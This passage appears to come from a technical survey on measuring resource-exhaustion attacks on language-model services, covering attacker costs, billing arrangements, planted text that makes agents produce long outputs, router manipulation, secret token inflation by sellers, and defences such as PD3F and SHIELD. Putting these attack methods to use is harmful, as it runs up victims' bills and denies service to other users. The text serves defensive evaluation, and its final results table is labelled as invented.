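Leaving out the cost of the search would make an attack with ten successes look 51 times cheaper than it is, but would hardly change the figure for 100,000 successes. The last row assumes the prompt keeps working. If the provider blocks it or replaces the model after ten successes, the attacker has paid $2.45 per success.

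In the example, a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. In practice, a failed attempt to lengthen an answer often produces a short one. If failed answers have 500 tokens, three failures and a success cost about $0.014 instead of $0.048. A low success rate is therefore less of a problem for an attacker who pays by the token than for one limited to a fixed number of requests.

### Comparing the two sides

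To compare the attacker's spending with the damage, both have to be in the same unit:

cost ratio = (victim's cost under attack − victim's normal cost) / attacker's total cost

Subtracting the normal cost matters because a large service spends a lot even without an attack. If a company normally pays $1,000 a day for its model, an attack that costs $25 and raises the bill to $1,050 has a ratio of 2, because it added $50. Dividing the whole bill by the attacker's spending would give 42, and the same attack would look even more efficient against a larger company.

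Gu and colleagues cite DeepSloth, the attack on image classifiers, as a rare case in which researchers reported the attacker's effort. In *A Panda?* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues report that the attack needed about 2 milliseconds on an NVIDIA V100 to alter each picture, which then took 3.6 or 10.5 milliseconds longer to classify, depending on the dataset.

That comparison is in milliseconds on both sides, but the attacker's time is spent on a GPU, while most of the victim's delay is the trip to a cloud server and back. The attacker does more arithmetic than the victim. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this might make the attack unattractive, and suggest that an attacker could reuse one alteration on many pictures.

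On another classifier, altering 10,000 pictures individually took 44 seconds, while computing one reusable alteration took 2 seconds. The reusable alteration takes less time overall for more than about 455 pictures, but it is much weaker. Hong and colleagues score how well a classifier saves work by stopping early, with 0 meaning that it never stops early. Individual alterations lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.01, while the reusable one lowered it only to 0.62.

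Tokens are also an unreliable common unit. A ratio of output to input tokens counts only the prompt as the attacker's expense, but an attacker who pays by the token also pays for the output. Converting both sides to money avoids this problem, although the result depends on current prices. An attack with a poor cost ratio can still be harmful. Gu and colleagues point out that someone who wants to delay a vehicle's reaction may be willing to spend a great deal.

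### Who pays for 8,000 tokens?

The same answer can make or lose the provider money, depending on who pays for it. The table assumes that the provider charges $1.50 per million output tokens, spends $0.50 computing them, and has spare capacity. In the last row, the victim would have received a 500-token answer anyway, so only the other 7,500 tokens count as damage.

| Arrangement | Attacker pays for the answer | Provider gains or loses | Someone else pays |
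|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker pays by the token | $0.012 | Gains $0.008 | Nothing |
| Flat subscription or free tier | Nothing extra | Loses $0.004 | Nothing |
| Stolen key | Nothing | Gains $0.008 | Key's owner, $0.012 |
| Application owner pays for visitors | Nothing | Gains $0.008 | Application owner, $0.012 |
| Agent reads planted text | Nothing | Gains $0.0075 | Agent's owner, $0.01125 |

An attacker who pays by the token is just buying computation, as long as the price covers the provider's costs and nobody else has to wait. Once the servers are full, other users do have to wait, and nobody is billed for that loss. *ThinkTrap* notes that provider rate limits, such as ten requests per minute, still allow a slow, steady attack. At that rate, the 8,000-token answers in the example would cost the attacker $7.20 an hour.

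An attack on a small server can do a lot of damage for little money. At $1.50 per million tokens, the 80 prompts that exhausted *ThinkTrap*'s server of consumer graphics cards would have cost at most $3.93. The same tokens would probably have harmed nobody if they had been spread over a large provider's servers.

With a flat subscription, the attacker's fee stays the same while the provider's costs grow with every token. *ReasoningBomb* is designed for this situation, and its attacker may hold several subscriptions to get around the limits on each account. At $0.50 per million tokens, a $20 monthly fee covers 5,000 answers of 8,000 tokens, or about 167 a day. A quota below that level would prevent a loss on the account, although the provider would still earn less than from an ordinary subscriber.

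*LingoLoop Attack* describes a free web service where the attacker pays nothing and the provider pays the whole cost of the GPUs, so charging by the token elsewhere does not deter the attack. The attacker still needs computing time to prepare the pictures.

With a stolen key, all 8,000 tokens count as damage, because the key's owner did not want the request. The thief does not need a special prompt, since ordinary requests also run up the bill. Longer answers help mainly when a request limit would otherwise slow the thief down. If the provider cancels the charge, it pays for the computation.

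The owner of a public chatbot is in a similar position, but the attacker doesn't have to steal anything. An attacker sending ten requests per minute would use up a $500 budget, enough for about 41,700 of these answers, in less than three days. The owner must then shut down the chatbot or keep paying. "Denial of wallet" originally described this kind of attack on cloud services that charge by use. *Persistent Billable State*, by Zhang and colleagues, traces the term to a 2021 paper on serverless computing, where customers rent computing power by the task instead of by the server.

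An attacker who plants text, as in OverThink, does not send the requests and may not know when an agent will read the text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the results of a tool the victim already uses but cannot access the victim's account with the model provider. Of the 69 attack sessions they priced, 51 cost the victim more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.404, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive benign session, which had a different task. The attacker can leave the altered results in place for many sessions at little extra cost.

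An attack can also make a victim pay more for the same number of tokens. Some applications use a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Iyer and colleagues describe an attack that adds a few tokens to a question so that the router chooses the expensive model. The attack raised costs up to eightfold on the commercial service OpenRouter. A test that only counted tokens would miss most of this added cost.

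### What researchers disclose about spending

Some studies report part of the attacker's cost. Manu and colleagues report that a full EOGen search takes about 10,000 queries, and Gao, Pang and colleagues report that their poisoned fine-tuning cost less than $1. Readers cannot compare these figures without knowing how many tokens the queries used.

The *ThinkTrap* threat model limits the number of tokens an attacker can use in the search, because queries to a commercial model cost money. *ReasoningBomb* moves the search to open models on the attacker's own machines and assumes that the attacker has enough computing power. This search adds nothing to the attacker's bill from the provider, but it uses GPU time, which a study that counted only paid queries would miss.

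Wang and colleagues recorded spending in their Fill and Squeeze tests and describe the economics of these attacks as underexplored. They compare the monetary cost of three ways to obtain a prompt: optimising it on an open model and transferring it, repeatedly querying the target, or writing a plain-language request. They used plain-language prompts partly because this method needs only one query and its answer. A weaker prompt that costs almost nothing to write can be a better choice than a stronger one that takes thousands of queries to find, especially if the attacker expects to use it only a few times.

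Zhang and colleagues give detailed costs for the victim but not for the attacker. They explicitly leave open how an attacker would gain control of the tool, how common such attacks are and what the motive would be. Taking over somebody else's service could easily be the attacker's largest expense, so their dollar figures don't establish whether the attack is cheap.

*Persistent Billable State* also cites Iyer and colleagues' audit of six well-known benchmarks as calling for researchers to report tokens, latency, the price of the model calls, the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity together. Iyer and colleagues want the first three measured for each request, along with whether the answer is correct, and the last two included in the threat model.

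Reporting these together would show how much a given increase in tokens matters on a particular server. But Iyer and colleagues' example of an attacker's budget is a number of queries per minute, which limits an attack's rate, not its cost. Five queries per minute may be free or expensive, depending on the account.

They also work through a benchmark design for one type of attack and list five metrics: token amplification, latency, the price of the calls under attack, correctness and throughput. All five measure effects on the victim or the service, so a benchmark built from that list alone would again leave out the cost of the search.

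### When the seller gains from longer answers

Charging by the token deters customers from requesting needlessly long answers, but it gives a dishonest seller a reason to produce them. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a provider-side token inflation attack. The seller secretly makes the model write more, then bills for the correct number of tokens, so checking the count reveals nothing wrong. If the seller adds 7,500 tokens to an answer at the prices above, the customer pays $0.01125 more and the seller keeps $0.0075 after paying for the computation. Because the attacker profits from each success, a ratio of victim cost to attacker cost no longer makes sense.

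Chen and colleagues tested five ways to lengthen a model's output on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to each request. Others add text to the customer's question, feed the model learned numbers that do not correspond to words, or fine-tune the model. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, average output rose by a factor of 10.2 to 720, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average.

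The largest increase was 720-fold, in large part because the normal answers were very short. Output was capped at 4,096 tokens, so the average could rise that much only if normal answers averaged fewer than six tokens.

Fine-tuning was the strongest method but also the easiest to notice. A language model judge rated 97% of answers as natural when the seller used a hidden instruction, but only 25% when the seller used fine-tuning. A seller who wants to keep customers would probably choose the hidden instruction.

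Customers cannot tell from length alone whether a seller has lengthened an answer, because they do not know how long it would otherwise have been. Chen and colleagues propose an audit that relies on diminishing returns. The first intervention sharply lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and further ones lower it only slightly. If a seller has already lengthened the answers, a customer's request for more detail should therefore have little effect.

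The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once as it is and once with an added request for a longer answer. If the two answers have L₀ and L₁ tokens, the relative gain is

R = max(L₁ − L₀, 0) / (L₀ + 1)

A question scores one point if R is at most 0.60, and a second point if the answer did not get longer. An increase from 100 to 300 tokens scores zero, an increase from 100 to 150 scores one, and a drop from 100 to 90 scores two. The audit flags the service if the three highest scores add up to at least 3. The audit requires 40 calls but no trusted copy of the model.

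A seller may try to escape detection by inflating only some answers, or by not inflating the answer when the customer asks for a longer one. The second tactic makes detection easier, because the inflated answer to the original question then looks even longer by comparison. Chen and colleagues tested the first tactic by varying the share of inflated requests from 0% to 100%. Their detection rate of 85.1% is an average over this range, so the audit catches sellers who inflate nearly every answer more often than those who rarely do. The average rises to 94.4% with 50 questions instead of 20.

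False alarms were rare for most models, but reached 7.3% for one model when it was given a harmless instruction to be helpful. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how an honest model responds to the request for more detail. If each question has a 2% chance of scoring one point, an honest service has a 0.7% chance of being flagged. If the chance per question is 10%, the chance of being flagged rises to 32%.

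This matters for the audit of 15 commercial services, which flagged seven. All seven were among the ten services that advertised a GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 model, and none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini was flagged. The newer models may respond less to a request for more detail than the open models on which Chen and colleagues set the threshold. Differences between sellers could also play a part, since two services advertising the same GPT-5.6 model scored 3 and 0. Chen and colleagues caution that a flag does not prove manipulation. Running the same questions on the model developer's own service would help to show whether the flags come from the model or the seller.

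## What would a fair test include?

The two 2026 surveys that found no common way to measure these attacks also propose what researchers should report. Zhang and colleagues ask for measurements of the model's output, the load on the hardware and the service people get, because an overlong answer shows up at these three levels in that order. Gu and colleagues list five points that every evaluation should cover.

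| Subject | Zhang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not included | Access, knowledge and budget |
| Model's work | Output length and latency | A measure of work that does not depend on the machine, alongside any time |
| Baseline | Not included | The benign cost, and whether it is an average or a worst case |
| Hardware | GPU and memory utilisation | Accelerator, batch size and serving program, needed to interpret any time |
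| Service | Throughput | An outcome for the whole system, such as missed deadlines or capacity |
| Defences | The same measurements as for attacks | Whether the test included a cap, budget or monitor |

Both proposals would report a count of the work, the time it took and the effect on the service, rather than a single score.

Zhang and colleagues ask for at least one measurement from each level where possible. A study could meet that minimum with output length, GPU utilisation and throughput without showing that the attack harmed anyone. GPU utilisation usually means the share of time in which the GPU is running any program, so one ordinary request can push it close to 100%. Operators also want high utilisation on a busy server. Memory readings have a similar problem, because vLLM reserves a fixed share of GPU memory when it starts. The share of the KV cache in use is more informative. At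 the service level, a test needs to measure the goodput of benign users instead of total throughput.

Gu and colleagues' reporting checklist covers the attacker and the baseline but does not fix the test conditions, so two teams could follow it fully and still choose different caps, traffic and prompts. Its fifth point covers whether an attack survives a defence, but not how the defence harms legitimate users, which the survey discusses elsewhere. Gu and colleagues also recommend reporting the absolute increase in missed deadlines, since a good service normally misses almost none.

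### Defences as test conditions

A fair test would include output caps, rate limits and filters, because few operators run a server without them. *Chatter Attack* tested several common defences in a simulated service.

| Condition | Running requests | KV cache in use |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% |
| Output cap | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% |
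| IP blocking, attacker keeps one address | 7.4 | 7.6% |
| IP blocking, attacker changes address | 19.3 | 18.7% |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 9.2% |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% |

The output cap and the reasoning monitor each removed about three-quarters of the increase in running requests, but no defence restored the normal level. When addresses changed, the server had more running requests with address blocking than with no defence. Blocking addresses is unlikely to strengthen an attack, so the difference probably reflects variation between runs. The rate limit's small improvement, from 17.4 to 16.4, could also be chance. The figures leave out any legitimate answers that the defences cut short or refused.

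Agents need limits that cover a whole task. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, count input and output tokens across all of an agent's model calls and limit the total. They report that the limit contains the attacks and preserves the agent's usefulness on benign tasks, provided the software enforcing it is trustworthy.

A memory quota would limit how much of the KV cache one customer can occupy. It directly targets the mechanism behind Fill and Squeeze, but nobody appears to have published a test of it against these attacks. Fair queuing serves customers in turn instead of in order of arrival. The nearest evidence comes from the budgets and priorities used against GateDrain. The global limit in that defence also lowered estimated accuracy for all benign users from 89.7% to 85.5%, because rejected inputs went to a weaker local model.

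Of these defences, only a limit that the serving software enforces guarantees a maximum length, according to Gu and colleagues. Asking a model to be brief, or training it to reason less, lowers the expected length. CoT-Valve, one of the training methods they review, cut reasoning on school mathematics from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker can search for prompts on which it fails.

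Even a firm limit protects only one stage. An output cap limits how long an answer can be, but not the work of processing the prompt. TrackShield, a defence for object trackers, limits how many objects enter the matching step. In one experiment the limit held, but an earlier step that it does not cover took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

### PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a scheduler with a method for ending long answers. It records each request's running time, peak memory, peak GPU utilisation, prompt length and answer length. It then compares the amount of resources used with the benign average, and the pattern of use with the benign pattern. Normal requests raise a user's reputation score, and a request that looks abnormal on both measures lowers it sharply. The scheduler serves the users with the highest scores first.

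The score also sets a soft cap on the length of each answer:

soft cap = Lmin + (S / S₀) × (Lmax − Lmin)

S is the user's current score, and S₀ is a new user's score. Lmax is the system's output cap, and Lmin is twice the average length of benign answers, capped at Lmax. Once an answer passes the soft cap, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token increasingly likely. Gu and colleagues classify PD3F as hard enforcement, but only Lmax is a firm limit.

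The main test used six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, ten benign users with five requests each, and a cap of 4,096 tokens. The attacks were AutoDoS, P-DoS and Geiping and colleagues' optimised prompts. In most settings, benign users completed more than four times as many requests per unit of time as with service in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as when users took turns. For AutoDoS, the gain over order of arrival was nearly 500%. Detection was also accurate, with average F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged requests that really are attacks, and 1 is perfect.)

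However, Zhang and colleagues set the server to handle only one request at a time to maximise the effect of the defence. Continuous batching already removes much of the delay that a long answer causes for the requests behind it, so the defence's benefit could be far smaller on a current server.

In the test without an attack, the 50 benign requests to Llama 70B took 7,916 seconds with PD3F and 4,750 seconds in order of arrival. Reordering requests that run one after another cannot change the total time much, so the answers must have been longer or the machine slower. On the other five models, benign throughput with PD3F was between 5% lower and 24% higher. Repeated runs would show whether the slowdown on Llama 70B was due to chance.

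Zhang and colleagues also checked accuracy on three smaller models, with 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 62% to 72% on Llama 8B and fell by four percentage points on the other two models. With 300 questions per model, chance can produce differences of about eight points, so the test could easily miss a real four-point loss.

None of the benign requests called for an unusually long answer. Zhang and colleagues note that such requests could fall into two regions of their classification that stayed empty in the experiments. The high detection scores therefore do not show how PD3F would treat someone who asks for a long report.

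### SHIELD

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter meant to stop an attack before the model starts to answer. The filter compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks, searches for known fragments, and then has a separate language model judge the prompt. If an attack still gets through and produces an overlong answer, other agents look for the part of the prompt responsible and add it to the database. For a new type of attack, they also rewrite the judging model's instructions.

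The table shows F1 scores in percent with Llama 2 as the protected model. The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Prompts optimised with white-box access | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

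SHIELD has a clear advantage only against AutoDoS, whose prompts read like ordinary requests. Against the other attacks, the much simpler perplexity filter comes within four points, and on EOGen it is slightly better. SHIELD's database started with 15 examples of each attack, so the scores mainly measure how well it recognises kinds of attack already in the database. SHIELD's team includes the creators of EOGen and RL-GOAL.

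A benign prompt has to pass all three stages. They take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds, so the filter adds about 1.8 seconds before the model can start, which is most of a two-second target for TTFT. In *Chatter Attack*'s defence experiment, the attack added only 18 milliseconds. An operator would gain from SHIELD only if attacks caused much longer delays, or if the early stages could settle most cases.

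An attacker could also target the filter's own language model. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest tightly capping its output, which is practical because the model only has to return a verdict.

They also criticise PD3F for tying its penalties to individual users, because an attacker can hold many accounts. PD3F's formula supports this objection, since a new account starts with S equal to S₀ and its first answer can run to the full output cap. SHIELD shares what it learns across all users but, unlike PD3F, does not cover poisoned models.

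### Scoring a defence

A test should report the harm a defence does to legitimate users as separate figures. F1 is a poor substitute because it depends on the share of attacks in the test data. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of benign requests. If half of the test prompts are attacks, its F1 score is 0.99. But if one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests include 1,000 attacks. The filter blocks 990 of them and 9,990 benign requests, or about ten benign requests for every attack blocked.

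Jailbreak research offers a model for this kind of scoring. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models and measured lost task accuracy, refusals of safe requests and extra tokens. On Gemma, a defence called Self-Defend let through none of the unsafe requests, compared with 11% without a defence. But it refused more than half of a set of harmless requests that contained alarming words, and easier harmless requests would have hidden much of this problem.

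For denial of service, the difficult benign cases are requests that need a long answer. A test should separately count how many of these answers a limit cut short and how many requests the service refused, because a truncated answer may still be useful. It should also score task quality separately, since a model that shortens its reasoning can give a complete but wrong answer.

Most defences have a setting that makes them stricter, and results at one setting can differ greatly from results at another. TrackShield lowered tracking accuracy by about one point at a mild setting, but at the strictest setting accuracy fell from 57.2 to 14.7. A study should therefore test at least a mild and a strict setting.

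The last score is the result against an adaptive attacker. Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they reviewed had faced an adaptive latency attacker, though their survey contains a partial exception, in which adapted attacks defeated all twelve simple image filters tested against GateDrain. Filters for language models may be just as fragile. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb's prompts got past an input detector 99.8% of the time and a combination of input and output detectors 98.4% of the time.

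An attacker can adapt even to a defence without a detector, such as an output cap, by staying just below the limit or spreading requests over several stages and accounts. To test this fairly, researchers can describe the defence to the attacking team and give the team the same search budget as before. The team should search on a separate copy of the system so that its practice runs do not affect the measured server.

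### How repeatable are latency measurements?

Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide small effects on other users. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, show how much careful procedure can reduce this variation. They ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on vLLM and one A100, using six prompt lengths and eight levels of load from 5 to 1,000 simultaneous users, and repeated each of the 144 configurations for a total of five runs.

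In one sequential isolation protocol, researchers do the runs one after another, 10 seconds apart, and restart the server whenever the prompt length changes. Each run begins with a 30-second warm-up that is excluded from the measurements. The standard deviation of the median time to first token (TTFT) across runs averaged 15.2% of its mean with the least controlled version of the procedure and 2.2% with the final protocol. The researchers added the controls in stages, so the results do not show which control helped most.

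This reduction in variation lets a study detect smaller effects. With five runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two conditions is about ±22% when the variation is 15.2%, and about ±3% when it is 2.2%. Wang and colleagues measured an increase of 3% to 5.7% in their first test. A study with 15.2% variation could not detect an increase that small, and one with 2.2% variation could clearly detect only the upper part of that range.

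Load matters far more than this variation. The median TTFT was 91 milliseconds with 200 users, 12 seconds with 500 and 18.5 seconds with 1,000. If a server's limit lies between 200 and 300 users, the same attack could look harmless at 200 and severe at 300. Olympio and colleagues tested no loads between 200 and 500 users, so they cannot say where the jump begins.

They present their figures as a reference for comparing systems, not as a forecast of live performance. Several features would need to change for a DoS test. Every answer had 512 tokens, whereas an attack works by changing that length. Each simulated user also waited for an answer before sending another request, so users sent fewer requests when the server slowed down. On a public service, new users keep arriving and the queue can keep growing. Regular restarts also clear the backlog that a long attack builds up, so a test should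 restart the server between runs but let each run last long enough for a backlog to form.

The low variation also applies only to the median. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the 99th percentile of time to first token was 8 to 95 times the median, depending on the model. Researchers who want to compare the slowest requests may need longer runs or more of them.

### A complete test

The following design combines these points in a test on one isolated server with no outside users. In this example, the server runs Qwen3-8B on a 48 GB card, with room for about 184,000 tokens in the KV cache. The researchers publish the model version, chat template, temperature and all server settings.

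| Part of the test | Setting in the example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | Black-box access, three accounts, 12 requests per minute in total, $50 for search and attack | That the attack won only through greater resources |
| Benign traffic | The same prompts at the same randomly chosen times in every run | That one condition had easier traffic |
| Equal-volume control | 12 ordinary requests per minute in place of the attack | That any extra requests would do the same damage |
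| Long legitimate control | 12 requests per minute that need long answers | That the damage is no worse than from heavy normal use |
| Load | Benign traffic at 30%, 60% and 90% of capacity | That the result holds only on an idle or nearly full server |
| Output cap | 1,000, 4,000 and 32,000 tokens | That the result depends on one cap |
| Defences | Off, then one at a time | That a defence gets credit for another one's effect |
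| Repetition | Five runs in random order, with a restart before each | That chance, time of day or leftover work explains the result |
| Recovery | 30 minutes of benign traffic after the attack | That a lasting backlog passes for a brief slowdown |

A request is on time if its answer is complete, the time to first token is at most 2 seconds and the time per output token is at most 100 milliseconds. Capacity here means the highest rate of benign requests at which 99% are on time. The score is the share of all benign requests sent that are on time. Refused and abandoned requests count as failures, so a defence cannot improve its score by refusing requests.

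The three caps matter because memory use grows with the square of the answer length. If r attack requests arrive per second, each answer runs to a cap of C tokens and the model writes v tokens per second, then r × C / v answers are in progress at any time. They hold C / 2 tokens each on average, so

tokens in the KV cache = r × C² / (2 × v)

With 12 requests per minute, r is 0.2. At 25 tokens per second, the attack occupies 4,000 tokens of cache under the lowest cap and 64,000 under the middle one, or 2% and 35% of the server's capacity. Under the highest cap it would need 4.1 million tokens, 22 times that capacity, and would fill the cache in under five minutes. The attack alone fills the cache at a cap of about 6,800 tokens. These estimates assume short prompts, a constant speed and enough places in the batch. A study that used only one cap could find either almost no harm or a complete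 failure, depending on the cap.

The ordinary control matches the attack's number of requests, which isolates the effect of their content. A second control could match the total number of tokens by sending many more requests with short answers. The same number of tokens occupies 20 times as much cache in answers of 4,000 tokens as in answers of 200, because each token stays in memory until its answer ends. If the attack did no more harm than this second control, its long answers would offer no advantage over a simple flood.

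Each run lasts 75 minutes: 5 for warm-up, 10 with benign traffic only, 30 with the extra traffic and 30 for recovery. Benign requests keep arriving at their set times even if the server falls behind. Recovery time runs from the last extra request until the share of benign requests answered on time has stayed at its level before the extra traffic began for five minutes.

The example tests six settings: no defence apart from the cap, rate and spending limits, a memory quota per customer, fair queuing, SHIELD and PD3F. Testing each with four kinds of extra traffic (none, ordinary, long legitimate and attack), three loads, three caps and five repetitions takes 1,080 runs. Adapted attacks on the five defences add 225. All 1,305 runs would occupy one server for 68 days, or four servers for 17. At the $3.07 per hour that Olympio and colleagues give for renting an A100 server, the computing would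 cost about $5,000, excluding any search for prompts.

The next table uses invented numbers to show part of a possible result at 60% load and a cap of 32,000 tokens. A real table would also give the range across the five runs for each figure.

| Extra traffic | Defence | Benign requests on time | 99th percentile of TTFT | Long legitimate answers completed | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
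| None | None | 99% | 0.8 s | – | – |
| Ordinary | None | 98% | 0.9 s | – | Under 1 min |
| Long legitimate | None | 91% | 3.1 s | 97% | 3 min |
| Attack | None | 38% | 140 s | – | 16 min |
| Attack | Memory quota | 96% | 1.4 s | – | 1 min |
| Adapted attack | Memory quota | 74% | 22 s | – | 8 min |
| Long legitimate | Memory quota | 97% | 1.2 s | 68% | Under 1 min |

In this example, adding 12 ordinary requests per minute makes 1 in 100 benign requests late. Adding 12 legitimate requests for long answers per minute makes 8 in 100 late, and adding 12 attack prompts per minute makes 61 in 100 late. Most of the attack's damage would therefore not result from legitimate requests for long answers sent at the same rate.

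The memory quota nearly restores the service under the original attack, but it recovers only about 60% of the loss once the attacker adapts. With the quota, 68% of long legitimate answers finish, down from 97%. That might be acceptable for a customer service chatbot with short replies, but probably not for a service that writes long reports.

A second table should report the hardware measurements that Zhang and colleagues ask for, along with the number of evictions and the share of the KV cache in use, to help explain the results. For instance, if benign users wait while the cache is half empty, a memory quota is unlikely to help, and the researchers should look for a scheduler fault or a full batch.
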